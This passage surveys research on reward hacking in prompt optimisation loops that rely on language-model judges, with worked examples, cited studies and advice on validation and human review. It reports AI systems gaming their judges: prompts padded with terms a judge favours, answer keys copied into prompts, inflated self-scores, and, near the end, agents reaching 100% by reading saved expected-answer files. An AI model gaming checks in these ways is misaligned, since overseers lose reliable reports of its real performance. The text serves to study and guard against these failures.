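Gao and colleagues measured what happens when strong optimisation exploits such errors. Human ratings would have cost too much, so a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for the raters. The researchers used its preferences to train smaller reward models, the proxies, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each proxy, either by reinforcement learning or by best-of-$n$ selection, which generates $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The gold model's score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept climbing.

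For best-of-$n$, the gold score followed the curve

$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),$$

where $d$ measures how far the selected answers have moved from the model's usual ones. The constant $\alpha$ sets the early gain and $\beta$ the rate at which the proxy's errors eat into it, so the curve peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$. The square of $d$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, which here equals $\ln n-(n-1)/n$. That is about 5.9 for 1,000 answers and 10.0 for 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose the formula from results with up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results with up to 60,000.

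Larger proxies and more training comparisons gave better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, a proxy did little better than chance. The size of the language model made less difference. A model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same for both.

The gold model stands in for human raters, so the experiment can't reveal errors in their ratings. The basic finding has lasted, however. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) still describes this experiment as the closest to its own work, and cites a later study that found the same rise and fall in methods that train on preferences without a reward model.

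A faulty proxy doesn't always produce that curve. Khalaf and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, true quality changes direction at most once with best-of-$n$ and similar methods. It can rise steadily, fall steadily, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise, depending on where the judge's errors lie.

### Five answers and two faulty judges

Wahi shows this with an example small enough to calculate exactly. A model has five possible answers, and two judges each make a different mistake.

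| Answer | Probability at the start | True reward | Judge A's score | Judge B's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

The average true reward at the start is 0.3085. Judge A scores the common answers almost correctly but overrates d and e, which are rare. Judge B scores every answer almost correctly except answer a, which is both the worst and the most common.

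To find what best-of-$n$ returns, list the answers from the lowest score to the highest and let $F_i$ be the total starting probability of answer $i$ and all those below it. The chance that all $n$ samples rank no higher than $i$ is $F_i^{\,n}$, so the chance that $i$ is the winner is

$$q_n(i)=F_i^{\,n}-F_{i-1}^{\,n}.$$

With Judge A, the formula gives these results.

| Samples | Chance of c | Chance of d | Chance of e | Judge A's average score | True reward |
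|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 3.5% | 0.5% | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| 8 | 55% | 24% | 4% | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| 100 | 2% | 59% | 39% | 0.95 | 0.29 |
| 1,000 | 0% | 1% | 99% | 1.00 | 0.10 |

In a small sample, d and e rarely appear, so selection mostly replaces a and b with the excellent answer c. With eight samples, the true reward rises to about 0.68. In a large sample, d or e nearly always appears and is selected. By 100 samples, the true reward is below its starting point, and it keeps falling towards 0.10, the value of e, while Judge A's average score rises throughout.

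Wahi's second method is a rough model of prompting. It has a single parameter, $t$, which can range from −2 to 2. The method multiplies each answer's probability by $e^{tf}$, where $f$ is −1, 0, 1, 1.5 and 2 for the five answers, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Changing $t$ therefore shifts all the probabilities together, as one instruction might. Wahi doesn't suggest that real prompts follow this formula.

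Judge A's score is highest at $t=2$, where it is 0.792 and the true reward is 0.603. At that point, answer c has a probability of 47%, d has 28% and e has 11%. Answer e would become the most likely if the dial could turn much further, but c is still the most likely when the dial reaches its limit.

With Judge B, the same limit gives no protection. The highest-scoring setting is now $t=-2$, which raises the probability of a, the worthless answer, from 50% to 92%. The true reward drops to 0.042 while the judge's score reaches 0.870. Best-of-$n$ also fails with Judge B, with no early improvement. Picking the higher-scoring of just two samples cuts the true reward to 0.18.

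A method has to change the model's behaviour a lot to exploit Judge A's worst mistake, which concerns an answer the model almost never gives, whereas Judge B's mistake concerns something the model already does half the time. In the shop, a judge that accepts "billing" for every refund request would resemble Judge B, because the solver already tends to answer "billing". One short sentence in the prompt could make the solver give that answer every time, and a cap on the number of edits, like SkillOpt's, would not prevent this.

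### An author and a judge in the same conversation

Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, looked for this kind of divergence in a loop that doesn't change the model's weights. They had a language model revise each of 23 human-written college application essays five times. The same model was both judge and author. It scored the essay from 1 to 10 on grammar and punctuation, depth, detail, style and overall quality, and suggested improvements. It then rewrote the essay accordingly.

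Human raters used the same written criteria. Three of them scored each version, and no rater saw two versions from the same series of revisions.

With GPT-3.5, the judge and the human raters gave the original essays similar scores. The judge's scores then rose far above the raters' and stayed high, while the raters' fell at the last revision. Both sets of scores kept rising only for grammar and punctuation. With GPT-4, the judge was also too generous, but less so, and the raters' scores were rising towards the end.

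In a control experiment, a second GPT-3.5 judge received one essay at a time, without the earlier conversation, and its scores stayed close to the human ones. So GPT-3.5 could judge these essays roughly as people did, and something about taking part in the conversation inflated the first judge's scores.

Pan and colleagues then gave each role either the last round of the conversation or the last three. When author and judge had the same history, the scores diverged from the human ones, and more so with three rounds than with one. When one role had three rounds and the other had one, the difference from the human scores was no longer statistically significant. The amount of history can't explain this, because the unequal pairs had more history than the pair with one round each. Pan and colleagues suspect that identical histories lead both roles to misread the criteria in the same way. With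 only 23 essays per setting, though, a moderate difference could easily fail to reach significance.

Earlier scores in the conversation may be part of the cause. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) gave newer judges, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the same answers with no history, with a note that the answer was a revision, and with both that note and an earlier score. It concluded that earlier scores compromise a judge's independence. PrefPO's judge reads only the new outputs, which avoids much of this problem.

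### Tests on newer models

Zhou (2026) tested newer but small models in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*. The judges weren't shown the correct answers, but Zhou had them and could measure the proxy gap directly.

In the test closest to prompt optimisation, which involved no training, Qwen3-1.7B wrote 16 programs for each of 120 programming problems, judged them without running them, and kept one that it approved of. With only one program per problem, its approval rate was 20 points higher than the real pass rate on hidden unit tests. With 16 to choose from, the gap grew to 59 points. The model approved about 88% of the selected programs, but the pass rate rose only from 27% to 29%.

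Zhou also trained models on their own verdicts. Qwen3-4B answered grade-school maths questions in a format chosen to keep its accuracy low by leaving little room for reasoning. After two rounds, the judge's approval rate had risen from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, the approval rate stayed level, so the rise came from training on the verdicts rather than from training in general.

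A short calculation shows when a loop is most exposed. Let $a$ be the solver's accuracy, $f$ the share of wrong answers that the judge approves and $m$ the share of right answers that it rejects. Then

$$g=(1-a)f-a\,m\;\le\;1-a.$$

The gap can't be larger than the solver's error rate. At 20% accuracy it can reach 80 points, and at 95% accuracy only 5. When Zhou let Qwen3-4B reason before answering, it was 84% accurate before training on the verdicts, and the gap after training was 9 points.

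The wrong answers also fooled judges that had played no part in the training. Qwen3-14B, a larger model, approved 57% of the wrong answers before training and 77% after it. Three judges from different companies all approved the same wrong answer 44% of the time before and 55% after. Zhou's explanation is that every judge who reads a finished answer assesses how plausible it looks, and the training produced more plausible errors. (A judge that had to write down its own answer first was much harder to fool.)

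When Zhou repeated the training with Gemma-3-12B under identical conditions, scores inflated in only three of five runs.

A fall in quality also does not prove that a loop has exploited its judge. *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* (2026) had a model revise its transcriptions of tables eight times in response to a judge. On one dataset, the average similarity to the correct table, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.792 to 0.772. On another, it barely changed. The loss on the first dataset was the same size when the model received only its last version and a general request to improve it, without the judge's comments, so the rewriting itself seems to have caused the loss.

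### Prompts that game the criteria

In these experiments the loop revised or selected answers, but a prompt optimiser can write the exploit into the instructions. *PrefPO* calls this prompt hacking and looked for it in IFEval-Hard, the set of requests whose constraints a program can check. One request required at least 50 sentences, and TextGrad rewrote the prompt to require exactly 65. Other rewritten prompts cut a 300-word limit to 200 or banned words that the original request allowed.

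Such edits make sense as a safety margin, since a model that aims for 200 words will rarely exceed 300. The checking program is right that the answer obeys the limit, but the score doesn't reflect that the user may have wanted all 300 words. The false statement that every Web of Lies puzzle has a definite answer likewise raised accuracy by ruling out a legitimate response.

| | Prompts flagged as hacking | Requests passed in all 20 attempts |
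|---|---|---|
| TextGrad | 86% | 84.5% |
| PrefPO | 37% | 82.4% |
| PrefPO with an instruction to make minimal changes | 31% | 75.7% |

GPT-4.1 flagged the prompts by majority vote over three runs. It also flagged 12.8% of the original prompts, which no optimiser had changed. If it caught every real case and wrongly flagged 12.8% of the rest, the real rates would be about 84% for TextGrad and 28% for PrefPO, and the false alarms would make the difference between the two look too small. But the false-alarm rate may have been higher for TextGrad, because its prompts were on average nearly 15 times as long as the originals, against nearly 5 times for PrefPO, and a longer prompt contains more that could be flagged. No people checked the flags. TextGrad probably does hack more often, but the exact rates are uncertain.

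An optimiser can raise its score without improving the model's work. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a working system in which a model reviewed documents and explained the problems it found, and a judge compared its explanations with those of human reviewers. The judge was highly sensitive to certain standard terms. The optimiser changed the prompt so that every explanation began with a block of text full of those terms. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the model's precision in finding problems did not improve.

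In the other case, the prompt under optimisation told a model how to rate software from 1 to 5, and the proxy score was the average error of the model's ratings against reference ratings. One edit replaced the entire scoring guide with a placeholder. The model then wrote prose with no ratings, and the program that collected the ratings silently entered a 3 for everything. The average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, because the original prompt had produced too many 4s and 5s, and the loop promoted the placeholder prompt. The fault was in the code that turned answers into a score, not in a judge, so even a loop with reference ratings can reward a useless prompt.

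Both cases come from one engineer's account. They establish that such failures happen in practice, but not how often.

### A lenient judge and a strict one

If an optimiser fits its prompts to one judge's preferences, those prompts should score worse with another judge. Elganayni, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting LLM-as-a-Judge Disposition on Free Text Legal QA via Prompt Optimization*, tested this on open questions from Swiss law exams. They ran ProTeGi for six rounds with feedback from either Qwen3-32B, a lenient judge, or DeepSeek-V3, a stricter one. Four models answered the questions, and each criticised and edited its own prompt. Both judges then scored the final prompts on 2,541 new questions. The table gives the gains over the benchmark's original prompt, in points out of 100.

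| Model answering | Lenient judge guided the search: lenient score | Strict score | Strict judge guided the search: strict score | Lenient score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | +5.5 | +7.2 | +3.4 | +2.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | +4.2 | +3.5 | +2.8 | +1.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | +6.5 | +3.9 | +4.7 | +3.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | +6.7 | +12.1 | +6.0 | +5.8 |

Every prompt's score also improved with the judge that had not guided the search, so the gains don't depend on one judge's quirks alone. More surprisingly, on three of the four models, the strict judge gave higher scores to prompts from the lenient judge's search than to prompts from its own.

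Elganayni and colleagues attribute this to the kind of feedback each judge gave. The strict judge mostly objected to content that an answer should have left out, and the editor turned these objections into narrow prohibitions. For example, one prompt named an article of the Swiss criminal code and two other articles that the model should not bring up in its place. The lenient judge more often pointed out omissions, which led to general outlines such as issue, legal basis, analysis and conclusion. This explanation fits the prompts, but the study compared only two judges, which differ in more than strictness.

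It is harder to tell whether the answers became legally better. The researchers read ten of the answers whose scores had risen most and found them more detailed and legally plausible than the originals, but all ten were also longer. Answers chosen for their large gains are not a fair sample, and no outside lawyers graded them without knowing which prompt had produced which answer. Agreement between the judges doesn't settle the question, because both may give higher scores for length or a tidy structure. Self-feedback shows no sign of inflating the scores further, since the gain when Qwen3-32B judged its own answers was the smallest of the four in the first column.

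### How serious is the risk?

Label-free optimisers such as UPA did raise accuracy on real test questions, so a flawed judge can guide a useful search, at least for a while. Those searches tried at most about 100 prompts, whereas Gao and colleagues went up to 60,000 answers. The difference is only mildly reassuring, because best-of-$n$ finds overrated answers by chance, while an editor that uses the judge's comments can write them directly. A single edit was enough to fill the explanations with terms the judge rewards.

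Stronger judges reduce the problem but don't solve it. Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models held up better, and in the essay experiment GPT-4 inflated its scores less than GPT-3.5. When Zhou gave the same 16 programs per problem to a judge nearly five times as large, the gap after selection was 38 points instead of 59. Stronger solvers also help, because they make fewer errors for a judge to overlook. But people mostly optimise prompts for tasks that the solver still gets wrong, where this helps least. Gao and colleagues warn that their models were too weak to manipulate a judge deliberately, and that their results may not carry over to models that can.

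Comparing two answers removes any bias that affects a judge's scores for both equally, and seems easier for weak judges. *To Reason or to Fabricate* (2026) found that small models did little better than guessing when they scored single answers, and were more stable when they compared pairs. *PrefPO* suggests that comparisons lead to more cautious edits, and that editing only the losing prompt gives hacks less chance to build up. Either could explain why PrefPO had a lower rate of prompt hacking than TextGrad, but the two methods differ in too many ways for the experiment to show which, if either, is responsible.

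Other evidence for comparisons needs a similar qualification. *A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF* (2025) reports much less reward hacking when training uses a pairwise reward model, but attributes this mainly to comparing each new answer with ground truth, which a label-free loop doesn't have. According to the survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a judge's tendency to favour an answer for its position is strongest when the two answers are close in quality. Late in a search, most candidates are variations on the same prompt, so many pairs will be close. A judge that overrates long answers will also do so in comparisons.

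Using several judges has had mixed results. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), another survey, cites evidence that groups of reward models substantially reduce overoptimisation. Using a group helps to the extent that its members make different errors. Zhou's three judges often accepted the same wrong answers, and when Zhou trained a model to satisfy all three at once, the share of wrong answers that all three accepted rose from 41% to 73%.

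One advantage of prompt optimisation over retraining here is that anyone can read the result. A person who knows that the original request said "at least 50" sentences can spot a demand for exactly 65, or a missing scoring guide. An outline for legal answers is harder to assess because it looks like good advice, and a reader can't tell from the prompt whether it improved the legal reasoning or only produced the kind of answer that both judges like.

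## What outside evidence adds, and where in the loop it matters

To settle whether the Swiss exam answers had improved, lawyers could have graded them without knowing which prompt produced each one. Evidence of this kind is expensive, so it matters where a loop uses it. For instance, the shop's staff could spend an afternoon on any one of four jobs.

| What the staff do | Where the evidence enters | What it can correct |
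|---|---|---|
| Label messages for the critic to read | The critique | A critic that mistakes right answers for wrong ones, or the reverse |
| Label messages for the selector to test prompts on | The choice between prompts | Edits that sound sensible but lower accuracy |
| Score answers that the judge has also scored | The tuning of the judge | A judge that is too lenient or misreads the filing policy |
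| Read a sample of the final prompt's answers | The last check | Faults that the rest of the loop has missed or rewarded |

Software tools can supply some of this evidence for code. A compiler message identifies the faulty line, and a failed test gives an input that breaks the code. A label gives only the right answer, so the critic still has to work out why the solver missed it.

### Correct labels and bad edits

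Knowing the right answer to one question doesn't tell an editor what general rule to write. Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, used GEPA to improve the two prompts of an agent that searches a collection of documents and writes reports with citations. The optimiser learned from 24 questions with known answers, and the selector used 24 others. Some of the new rules were sensible, such as giving each claim its own citation. But the optimiser also copied training questions into the prompts, along with their answers and source addresses. This copied material made up 52% of one winning prompt and 39% of the other.

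The key didn't help even on the questions it covered. On a combined score for correctness and citations, which runs from 0 to 1, the new prompts gained 0.079 on 500 questions about other topics and 0.090 on the 24 training questions, where the key should have helped most. The agent answered 92% of the training questions correctly with both the old and new prompts. The selector probably kept the key because it came with useful rules and did little harm to the score.

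Other edits make the prompt worse. In the document-review system that Wahi describes, a critic and an editor worked from labelled failures, and another model reviewed each edit. One approved edit cut the pass rate on a set of cases from 88.9% to 33.3%. The system detected the drop by rerunning the cases, then restored the old prompt.

Evidence in the critique is still valuable. The comparison of GEPA with GRPO couldn't isolate the effect of detailed feedback, but Lumer and colleagues ran GEPA both with and without it. When the feedback identified dead links, irrelevant pages and unsupported claims, the resulting prompts gained 0.075 on 120 new questions, whereas they lost 0.021 when GEPA received the same judgements as a single number. Each figure averages only two runs, but the direction fits the information argument.

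The labels also have to be right. Melcer and colleagues' loop tolerated wrong labels on science and logic questions, but they did damage in Wahi's system, where a data-loading error marked some faulty contracts as compliant. The model correctly reported that one of these contracts lacked mandatory tax clauses, but its answer was scored as a mistake, so the optimiser deleted the tax rules from the prompt.

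### Why the winning score is too high

Testing every edit on labelled examples protects the loop from most bad edits, but it introduces an error of its own. Suppose a prompt sorts 80% of the shop's messages correctly, and the shop tests it on 50 labelled ones. The standard error of the score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8\times 0.2}{50}} = 0.057,$$

or 5.7 points. Now suppose the shop tests 20 prompts that are all exactly this good. If their errors are independent, the highest of the 20 scores will be on average about 1.87 standard errors above the truth. The winner will therefore look about 10 points better than it is, and the shop will expect 90% accuracy from a prompt that delivers 80%.

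*A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) stresses that this happens whenever someone compares several options on the same labelled data and reports the best score, even if no model is trained.

In practice the errors aren't independent, because all 20 prompts sort the same 50 messages. An easy batch raises every score and has little effect on which prompt wins. What inflates the winner's score is its luck on the messages where the prompts differ. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the errors in any two prompts' scores, the expected overstatement is about

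$$1.87\,\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}\,\sqrt{1-\rho}$$

for 20 prompts of accuracy $p$ and $n$ messages. A correlation of 0.5 reduces it to 7.5 points. For prompts that are 80% accurate, this means that on 16% of messages one of any two prompts is right and the other wrong. The shared luck remains, however, and an easy batch still makes all the prompts look better than they are.

A loop usually reuses its test messages in every round, which makes the problem worse. Each round gives more prompts a chance to score well by luck, and the current best prompt keeps its lucky score, which a better prompt may fail to beat. Once a held-out set has been used to choose a prompt, it can't give an unbiased measure of that prompt, so the shop needs a final set of messages that the critic, editor and selector have never used.

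### How large the error gets

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) measured how much scores were overstated when small Qwen models rewrote their own instructions in a loop. In each of 20 rounds, the model wrote four new versions, and the loop kept the best one if it beat the current version on a fixed set of labelled examples. With 16 examples in that set, the final prompts scored 13 to 20 points higher on it than on 600 examples the loop had not used. With 256 examples, the difference was 1 to 5 points. On one task, sorting messages from bank customers, the loops with 16 examples showed a gain of 12.5 points although accuracy had not improved.

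Hu and Tang found the same problem in GEPA, with the newer Qwen3.5-4B as the solver and a larger model writing the prompts. These are the gains in percentage points when GEPA had 16 validation examples.

| Task | Gain on the validation examples | Gain on 600 untouched examples |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting questions by type | 38.8 | 19.2 |
| Sorting bank customers' messages | 18.8 | 1.2 |
| Grade-school maths | 6.2 | −0.9 |

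With 256 validation examples, the reported and real gains differed by at most 3 points. The larger set made GEPA's reported gains more accurate but did not improve its prompts. With a budget of 2,250 runs, the real gain on sorting questions was 18.5 points with 16 examples and 19.0 with 256. The small set left enough runs to collect 91 candidates instead of 9, which probably made up for the less reliable choice among them. In the simpler loops, a larger set did lead to better prompts for sorting questions, though not for maths.

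Hu and Tang found that a stricter test for accepting edits did no better over whole runs than accepting any apparent improvement. Their test chose a winner on half of the examples and accepted it only if it also beat the current prompt on the other half. Scoring the first and last prompts on 64 untouched examples at the end was more useful. This took a tenth as many runs as the smallest loops used for testing candidates, and it removed the average bias. Single estimates were still off by about six points, so measuring a gain of only a few points takes several hundred examples.

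### Exploring more and validating less

Testing prompts uses far more tokens than writing them. In one of Wahi's runs, the critic, editor and reviewer used about 15,000 tokens, while running the test cases used about 45 million. *Explore More, Validate Less* (Zhou and Cheng, 2026) therefore presents a method aimed at testing fewer prompts in full. GEPA validates every prompt that passes its small first test, whereas this method first builds a pool of 100 prompts using only training examples, then chooses 20 for full validation.

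The method builds the pool by running up to five prompts at a time on 15 training questions each. It then sorts the answers into groups of three, with at least one mistake in each group, and the model diagnoses the mistakes and writes a revised prompt for each group. A revision joins the pool if it beats its parent on the same three questions, and it can then be revised in turn. After the 20 full validations, usually on 300 examples each, the method evaluates the prompt with the best score on a separate test set.

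The method averaged 45.2% on five benchmarks with Qwen3.5-9B in every role and the prompts to validate chosen at random. GEPA, with a budget of 30 full validations, averaged 43.0%, and the starting prompts averaged 41.4%. With Llama 3.1 8B, the method averaged 22.0%, GEPA 21.3% and the starting prompts 19.4%. The largest gain over a starting prompt was 11.22 points, on HotpotQA.

Zhou and Cheng also trained a small neural network to help pick which prompts to validate. It beat random choice in five of ten comparisons and did worse in the other five. The pool apparently contained enough good prompts for a random 20 to include one. This fits Melcer and colleagues' finding that validation helped mostly by giving the loop more prompts to choose from. The comparison with GEPA did not match total costs, and both models are small.

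Running fewer validations also gives prompts fewer chances to score well by luck, but the winning score is still inflated. If 20 equally good prompts with a true accuracy of 50% were each tested on 300 examples, with independent errors, the best score would be about five points too high on average.

### New messages, same judge

An untouched test set corrects for luck only if it is scored reliably. Suppose a fifth of the shop's messages ask for refunds on returned goods, and the judge wrongly accepts "billing" for all of them. A prompt that sends these messages to billing and sorts 90% of the others correctly has a true accuracy of 72%, but if the judge makes no other mistakes, it approves 92%. It would also approve about 92% of a thousand new messages, and the close match between the old and new scores would be falsely reassuring. Staff labels on 50 of the new messages would give an accuracy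 estimate near 72%, with a standard error of about six points.

According to Wahi, new inputs and a new evaluator cannot replace each other, because new inputs can reveal that a prompt has memorised its examples, while a new evaluator can reveal that it has exploited the old evaluator.

Lumer and colleagues also used language models as judges on their 500 test questions, so they checked those judges. One of the researchers labelled 48 citations without seeing the judges' verdicts. On whether a source supported the claim, the judge agreed with the researcher in 80% of the usable cases, and most of its errors were too lenient. Claude Opus 4.8, which comes from a different company than the original judges, also agreed with the researcher 80% of the time. When Claude rescored 12 of the test questions, the new prompts led by 0.129, compared with 0.069 from the original judges. The gain therefore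 doesn't seem to depend on one company's judges, but the check was small.

### Tuning the judge

Expert ratings can also improve the judge. Wahi had a model rate 54 software directories from 1 to 5, and with the original instructions it matched the reference rating exactly 46.3% of the time. Four rewrites with tighter definitions, score limits for known defects and extra checking steps did no better, matching between 42.6% and 46.3% of the time. When Wahi then kept the scoring criteria the same but had the judge write its reasons before its score, agreement rose from 42.6% to 51.9%.

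A plausible explanation is that a judge that starts with the score can only justify it afterwards. However, the evidence is thin. The count rose from 23 directories to 28, based on single runs, and was 25 with the original instructions.

Tuning a judge can also overfit. One version reached 80% agreement on the 15 directories used for tuning, but only 51.9% on all 54. Part of the drop may come from differences in how the directories were labelled. Engineers had scored only 15, and a model adjusted to match their scores had labelled the other 39, so most of the test measured agreement with another model. If the tuning set was the engineers' 15, as seems likely, the judge matched about 12 of their ratings and 16 of the model's 39.

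A well-tuned judge can become less accurate when the cases it judges change. In *PromptOps*, Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026) call this judge drift and propose updating the judge's prompt whenever enough new human ratings arrive. They tested this on customer-service conversations that people had rated from 1 to 5 for bias, toxicity and misuse of personalisation. Each run had 500 conversation turns, and the mix of ratings changed abruptly after turn 214.

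One version had a stronger model write 12 new scoring guides at each update and kept whichever best matched recent ratings. It was tested with GPT-5.4-nano as the judge on streams that began with low ratings. Before the change, its typical error was 58% smaller than a fixed prompt's. Just after the change it was 12% larger, and by the end of the run it was 25% smaller. All 12 setups tested lost some of their advantage at the change. By the end they were all ahead of the fixed prompt again, but most had not regained their earlier lead.

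Updating the prompt whenever recent errors grew too large usually worked as well as or better than updating it on a fixed schedule, though the researchers tested this with only two optimisers.

Kleinkop and colleagues describe their feedback as "oracle-like" because a human rating arrived immediately after every turn, with no errors or disputes. A shop with such a rating for every message would have little need for a judge. In practice, ratings would arrive late and cover only some messages, and they might contradict each other. The experiment therefore shows what updating can achieve under favourable conditions.

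### What other models can add

When labels are scarce, a second model is the obvious substitute. It has different weights and may contain information that the first one lacks. Wu and colleagues, for example, got better prompts for geometric shapes by using a stronger judge. But models trained on similar text in similar ways may share mistakes.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 as judges on 400 pairs of answers where the better answer was known. Each judge was right 91% to 93% of the time, but all three made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. Among the leading models tested, errors were about as strongly correlated between companies (0.42) as between three Gemini models from Google (0.40), so using a judge from another company added little independence.

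Shared errors also limit what a panel can do. If $k$ judges have an average error correlation of $\bar\rho$, averaging them reduces random error only as much as averaging

$$k_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\rho}$$

independent judges would. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine judges from seven model families on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The reference answer was the majority view of 100 people. With a correlation of 0.39, the nine judges were worth 2.2 independent ones, and no number of similar judges could be worth more than 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. On a second set of sentences, the best member beat the panel by 84.2% to 77.7%. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong about 9% of the time.

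A panel with more effective votes can be less accurate. Hossain and colleagues added five weaker open models to six leading ones, which raised the effective votes from 1.9 to 3.8, but the mixed panel was right less often (91.5%) than GPT, Claude and Grok alone (93.3%). *SynthAVE* (2026), a paper on labelling product data for online shops, reports that 21 judge setups amounted to only 2.6 effective votes but still outperformed any single judge. The judges' errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so giving the same model a new prompt added less independence than using a model from another family.

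Hossain and colleagues recommend labelling a small set of examples to find mistakes the judges share, because agreement among the judges can't reveal them. Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that when a judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, no method of correcting the judge's scores can reduce the number of labels needed by more than half.

### Separate contexts and smaller edits

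A new conversation removes the influence of the old one, which seems to have inflated the scores in Pan and colleagues' essay experiment, but the model still has the same gaps in knowledge. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, had Claude Opus 4.6 write 30 programs, documents and scripts, planted five errors in each, and had the same model review them. A review in a fresh conversation had an F1 score, which penalises both missed errors and false alarms, of 28.6%, compared with 21.7% for a second review in the original conversation.

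A single review in the original conversation scored 27.1%, which was statistically too close to the fresh review's score to distinguish the two. The paper's first version reported an advantage for the fresh review, but this disappeared when Song averaged several runs and excluded one whose records could not be verified. The fresh reviews found only 27% of the planted errors.

*SkillOpt* (2026) caps edits, warning that unlimited rewriting can erase useful rules or fit the text to one local failure. The cap preserves more of a prompt that already works, but it doesn't show whether the new text is right. Wahi points out that a single edit can replace a large block and that many small edits can add up. Even with a cap, an optimiser could build, a few lines at a time, an answer key like the one in the research agent's prompts.

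### The last check by people

Short edits make a prompt easier for a person to review. Wahi suggests asking whether a rule would still be correct with an entirely different set of test cases. A limit on contract length passes this test if it is set by law, but the same limit fails if the optimiser inferred it from three cases that happened to go wrong. The two rules may have identical wording, so the reviewer needs to know where the limit came from.

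A reviewer would reject the answer key in the research agent's prompts at a glance. Lumer and colleagues removed it and tested the remaining rules on 100 new questions. The shorter prompts kept 0.047 of the full prompts' 0.083 gain, and the difference could be due to chance. A reviewer could therefore have deleted nearly half of the text without a clear loss.

People also need to look at the answers and how the model got them. In one of Wahi's early tests, agents scored 100% on 47 contract cases because they had found saved files containing the expected answers. Without access to those files, they scored 68.1%. They were caught because they matched a faulty reference answer that treated an ordinary full stop as a serious violation, which no honest reading of the contract would produce. Wahi now plants such cases so that a perfect score triggers an investigation.
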